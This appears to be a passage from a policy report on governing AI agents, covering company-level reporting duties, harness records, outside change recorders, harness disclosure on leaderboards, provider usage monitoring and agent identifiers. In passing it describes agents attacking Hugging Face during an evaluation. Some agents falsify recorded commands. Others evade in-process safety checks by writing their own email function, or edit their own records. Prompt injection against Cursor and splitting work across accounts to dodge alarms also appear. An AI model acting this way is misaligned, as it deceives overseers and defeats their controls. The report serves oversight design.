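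Their case against using models as the trigger starts with OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at maths and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the training threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in a Californian bill that year. Training compute is also hard to define. A law would have to specify whether it includes compute used to generate synthetic training data or repeat a failed run. It would also have to specify whether a cheaper model counts if its developer trained it using a better architecture discovered by a regulated model.

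A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the compute problem but give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. Rules on how AI is used have other problems, because a user can't detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training, and legislators can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose system. Such rules can also apply very broadly. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a Texas bill on consequential decisions could have required a business to write a risk plan before advertising a job on social media.

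Their trigger, offered only as an illustration, covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could instead count only spending on compute, or cover any company that has trained at least one model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. California's SB 53 is close to the second option because it combines a compute threshold with company-wide duties for large developers.

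A covered company might have to report regularly on its tests and precautions, and on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether through a new model, harness or training method. The law would not need to define when a modified harness becomes a new system. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. If ten firms reported every quarter, regulators would receive 40 scheduled reports a year, about half the number of stable releases of Qwen Code alone.

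The clearest advantage of placing reporting duties on companies is that they cover agents a developer uses only internally. A report filed at release would come too late for a model that the company is already using to trade on financial markets or automate its own research. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside the company, in an evaluation. The EU AI Act covers most internally used systems, according to an analysis cited in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), but how those duties apply in practice remains undeveloped. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a risk that no report on a single model would reveal. A company might have a highly capable agent without dangerous biological data and a weaker model with that data, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

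But a company can only report what it has noticed. OpenAI had not approved the message board its agents used, so a quarterly report written before the attack might not have mentioned it. The reporting duty would have been more useful for finding out which precautions were in place and what the company changed afterwards.

The sample wording also has a gap, because it counts spending on developing or training models. A company that spent $2 billion on harnesses and rented models could fall outside it. A developer might also try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Such a test would now count Cursor's spending together with SpaceX's.

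Small builders and open weights are a more serious problem. The ten-person cyber-research firm and Johan Land would both be far below $1 billion, and a duty on the developers of their models would cover only what those developers knew. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think the leading companies would still need duties, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

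*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as both models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art across a broad set of general benchmarks. This definition could cover some smaller companies. To apply it, a regulator would have to measure performance, whereas it can read spending or revenue from a company's accounts. The definition could also miss a specialised hacking agent, which need not do well on general benchmarks.

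Goemans and colleagues also object that licensing could protect established companies from competitors and that internal governance could become a box-ticking exercise. A company could appoint a risk officer and publish a policy without testing its new harness. This would be harder if companies had duties linked to specific decisions, such as a compulsory review before releasing a model with much longer reasoning or a harness that unlocks unexpected abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. Outside checks are currently weak even for a figure as simple as compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

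### A standard record of the harness

Even if large developers had to report, regulators and customers would still lack descriptions of the harnesses that other companies build. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record with an entry for each of their eight harness functions, plus the exact versions of the harness and model. The table shows the eight entries for the cyber-research agent, with invented details.

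| Component | Entry for the cyber-research agent |
|---|---|
| Planning | A lead agent divides the code among up to five subagents and stops when each has reported |
| Context and memory | Summarises old work near the context limit; keeps findings for 30 days |
| Tools | Command line, debugger, search over published exploits |
| Standing instructions | Test only the software the customer has named |
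| Sandbox | An isolated copy of that software, with no internet access |
| Permissions | Reading and debugging are automatic; running an exploit needs approval |
| Checks and logs | A second run must reproduce each flaw; the harness logs every tool call |
| Runtime | 50 million tokens and 12 hours per task, with three retries |

A description of the released product would soon be incomplete, because customers change settings and some agents change their own harnesses. Gertler and colleagues therefore ask for five records, covering the period from release to the end of a run. Here is how they might look for one run of the same agent.

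| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| What ships at release | Version 3.2, with the eight entries above |
| What may change | Customers may change the budget and approval rules, but not the sandbox |
| Configuration at the start of the run | As released, except that the customer has doubled the budget to 100 million tokens |
| Material changes during the run | An administrator lets exploits run without approval for one hour, then restores the rule |
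| Configuration and outcome at the end | Approval rule restored; two flaws confirmed |

A report on version 3.2 would have omitted both the doubled budget and the hour without approvals. A change is *material* if it alters one of the eight components, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The record lists the old and new settings, who asked for the change, who authorised it and how long it lasted. It does not include every model output or tool call.

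Gertler and colleagues filled in a similar example from Claude Code's public documentation. They found enough information for the release, but Claude Code produces none of the three records for individual runs. Someone could only partly reconstruct the changes from its session logs and permission events.

Harness records would help a tester rebuild the system and help investigators after an accident. In one reported flaw, Cursor was connected to a database through a tool integration, and an outside user could submit text that the agent would act on with its own authority. A harness record would have shown which controls were in force, though it would not have prevented the flaw.

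The record's main limitation is that it describes a configuration without measuring what that configuration can do. A reader would see that the cyber-research agent has a debugger and 50 million tokens, but not that it completes attacks its model's developer had reported as beyond the model's abilities. The developer could use the record to decide what to test. The record also has to be detailed enough to include settings that look trivial, such as the missing time limit that stalled many runs in the harness PI.

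### Parts lists, trade secrets and outside recorders

Gertler and colleagues compare their proposal with the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. A US executive order formalised the practice. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, companies can check their lists to see whether they are affected. The lists are only partial descriptions, but they made software supply chains easier to audit. A harness record could allow the same check if, say, a popular search tool turned out to be unsafe.

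The comparison has limits, because a parts list does not have to show what each part is allowed to do. The same debugger is a much smaller risk in a sealed sandbox than on a live company network. Parts can also change after a customer approves them. In a *rug-pull attack*, a supplier changes a tool after it has been vetted, and the tool remains trusted. A harness record therefore needs to include permissions and later changes as well as names and versions.

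Vendors may object that a description of the harness would reveal design choices to competitors. Gertler and colleagues reply that the public version can omit source code and private prompts. It can instead give a *hash* of each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly differ if the contents change. The public would learn that the instructions had changed without seeing them. An authorised auditor could later ask for the original file, recalculate the hash and compare the two. This check works only if the vendor keeps the files and the auditor has a right to see them.

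An agent that can edit its harness creates a harder problem, because it may also be able to edit the record. If it switches off an approval step, it could leave that change out of the record. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) similarly argue that an agent that can write code could get around safety checks that run inside its own process. For example, it might create its own function for sending email and never call the monitored email tool. Even if the agent never does this, nobody can audit or enforce such checks independently of it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

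Gertler and colleagues therefore want a separate recorder to log changes, using storage that the agent can't write to. The recorder could add entries but not alter earlier ones. Protected storage is not enough, because an entry can be false when it is recorded. In the OpenAI incident, some agents made the recorded command differ from the command that ran. The recorder should log each change where it takes effect, for instance in the system that enforces permissions, and regularly compare the log with the configuration it observes. Gaps in the entry numbers would reveal missing entries. The record should also list anything the recorder can't observe.

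Even a perfect record of the configuration would miss some harmful behaviour. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads confidential data and then sends an email outside the company. Its permissions may allow both steps and never change during the run. Detecting this behaviour requires a log of the agent's actions in order, which is more detailed and intrusive than a harness record.

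### Disclosing the harness with every score

No enacted law that Gertler and colleagues reviewed requires the record they propose, so they expect pressure to come from benchmark leaderboards and large buyers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had already asked leaderboards for something similar in May 2026. They argue that agent scores on long tasks are valid for comparing models only if each score comes with a description of its harness. Their seven-part "Harness Card" includes the tools, context rules, checks and step limits.

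The paper accepts two ways to compare models. One is to run every model in the same published harness. The other is to test at least two models, each in at least two harnesses, and report how much the scores vary. A single ranking can mislead because the order may change with the harness. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the second and GLM-5.1 in the fullest.

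They count six reversals among nine comparisons, where each comparison takes two models and checks whether their order changes between two harnesses. Six is the highest possible number. With three harnesses, any two models must finish in the same order in at least two of them, so each pair of models can produce at most two reversals. But if the models were equally good and chance alone decided their order, the expected number would be

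$$3 \times 2 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 4.5,$$

because each of the three pairs would have a three-in-four chance of producing two reversals. The result is therefore weak evidence that particular models suit particular harnesses. It is still a good reason not to rank these three models from a single table of scores.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues endorse shared harnesses but argue that disclosure would still be needed, because any harness suits some models better than others and companies want to compete on harness design. They agree that separating the model from the harness is artificial for customers choosing a product, who use the two together, but argue that a score that claims to rank models has to isolate the model's contribution.

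Disclosure in safety reports would help readers judge whether a low score reflects the model or a poor test. It would not add a score for a harness the developer never tried. It would also have no effect on builders who publish no scores, including those behind most of the commercial agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues.

### What model and cloud providers can see

Providers can see some use that builders never report. Ansari examined documentation from May 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service. All four count the tokens in each request, count hidden reasoning tokens separately, and link requests to an authenticated account. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content excluded or have no data retained. Google keeps them for 90 days as standard and 60 days for some designated models, but a slow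 campaign could last longer than any of these periods.

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use. That rating covers whether the underlying technology is available, not whether a finished safeguard exists. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, although a second rater rechecked seven and agreed exactly on five.

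*Customer checks*, known in banking as "know your customer" rules, would go beyond authenticating an account to verify who the customer is and why they need the service. They are easier to apply to training, where a few large customers book long jobs, than to everyday use, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. Goemans and colleagues cite an assessment by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that such rules conflict with other laws, including privacy laws. Checking the customer also may not reveal who uses the customer's product.

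Providers could also look for *unusual patterns of use*, such as a sudden jump in tokens. This might reveal a search for software flaws, since that kind of work benefits from large budgets. But large budgets are not rare enough to be suspicious by themselves. AISI's simulated network attack took at least 30 million tokens, but the coding study by Liu, Mang and colleagues set a target of 100 million for each session. With four agents, 14 problems and five sessions per problem, an alarm at that level could have gone off

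$$4 \times 14 \times 5 = 280 \text{ times}$$

for one harmless research project. An attacker could avoid the alarm by dividing the work among many accounts.

Goemans and colleagues think the signals are most promising in combination. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are misusing a model. An alarm that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent customers. If the provider investigated only customers who also set off a second, independent alarm of the same accuracy, it would investigate about eight of the ten and 100 innocent customers. In practice, the alarms would overlap more than this, because a legitimate security firm could set off both a content filter and an alarm for heavy use. Verifying customers' identities would help the provider recognise such a firm before inspecting any private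 logs.

Reading content is the most intrusive option, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs. It can also be technically impossible. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes confidential virtual machines, which major cloud companies already sell and whose contents the provider cannot read. The provider still configures the machine, so it would presumably know how much hardware the customer rents. Ansari found that none of the four providers offers this protection through its ordinary model service. The obstacle therefore mainly affects monitoring of customers who rent hardware and run a model themselves.

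### Identifiers for agents

One account may run many agents, and one agent may act through many accounts and websites. Goemans and colleagues suggest unique agent identifiers, which would help people trace an action to the agent responsible. An ordinary identifier would stay valid even if the agent gained powerful new tools after the identifier was issued.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a digital certificate that includes the agent's model and a hash of its complete list of tools. Each time the agent requests access, a verifier recalculates the hash. If an agent certified to write and test code installs a web browser, the hash no longer matches and the verifier denies access until a person or organisation approves the new list. A basic check took about 97 microseconds in Zhou's tests. A slower version, which took 13.8 milliseconds, would help companies protect trade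 secrets by letting an agent prove that it meets a particular condition without revealing all its tools.

Zhou works for a technology company and tested his own design, so these results need independent confirmation. When a tool's source code is private, the scheme hashes only the public description, so a supplier could change the code without changing the hash. Changes to an agent's memory do not affect the certificate either, although stored notes can alter what the agent does.

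Identifiers would help the developer of a model to group the cyber-research agent's requests and compare them with the firm's harness record. They would do little against criminals unless websites and other services refused agents without a certificate. Wide use of identifiers would also create a new privacy problem by making it easier to track a person's agent across services.

### Weights on private hardware

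What a provider can see depends largely on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Customer's identity | Amount of use | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Account details | Tokens per request | Usually, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement |
| Rented cloud hardware | Account details | Hardware and time | Often restricted by contract, and unreadable in a confidential machine |
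| Private hardware | None | None | None |

Someone who downloads open weights to a private computer can change the harness, raise the budget and remove the model's safety training without any provider having a record of it. A small enough model can run on consumer hardware, and longer reasoning can make up for some of its weakness. Customer checks at a cloud company would give some attackers a reason to switch to private machines.

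Records of chip sales show only who could run a large model, not what anyone does with it. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend defences that work wherever the model runs, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from obtaining dangerous material even if their use of AI went undetected. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

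### Combining these measures with model reports

Goemans and colleagues want these measures to add to model-level reports, not replace them. The table compares what each would reveal in four cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Model report | Company duty | Harness record | Provider signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm's cyber-research agent | Its abilities, if the developer tested a similar harness | What the model's developer has learned about it | Tools, budget and permissions | Heavy use for security work |
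| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Little before release | Known risks and precautions | Changes to the harness, with an outside recorder | OpenAI's own logs |
| GTG-1002's harness around Claude Code | Some of the hacking ability available to attackers | What Anthropic discovered | Nothing, since the group would not file one | Suspicious requests |
| Open weights retrained in private | Abilities before retraining | Nothing about the private copy | Nothing | Nothing |

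In the first case, the measures could work in sequence. The model's developer notices that one customer is using far more tokens than usual on security work, and an agent identifier links the requests to a single product. The developer asks the customer for its harness record, rebuilds the harness and repeats its own hacking tests. If the agent completes attacks that the model had failed, the developer updates its report and tells the regulator. The customer must describe its harness but does not have to pay for a full test programme.

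Every step depends on an agreement or a law, and most of these do not exist yet. The firm might refuse to share its record with a developer that sells a competing product, but it could send the record to a regulator or an independent tester instead. The developer might also prefer not to discover that its published results were too low. Requiring it to report what it learns would not remove that incentive, but requiring it to follow up on strong signals would make those signals harder to ignore.

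Critics warn that so many partial measures could overstretch regulators and produce a confusing patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues accept that some measures may prove unworkable, and describe cloud monitoring as largely uninvestigated. Leaderboard operators can require harness descriptions now, and legislatures can extend duties that large developers already have, but monitoring the content of cloud customers' work would first require answers to questions about privacy, cost and confidential computing.
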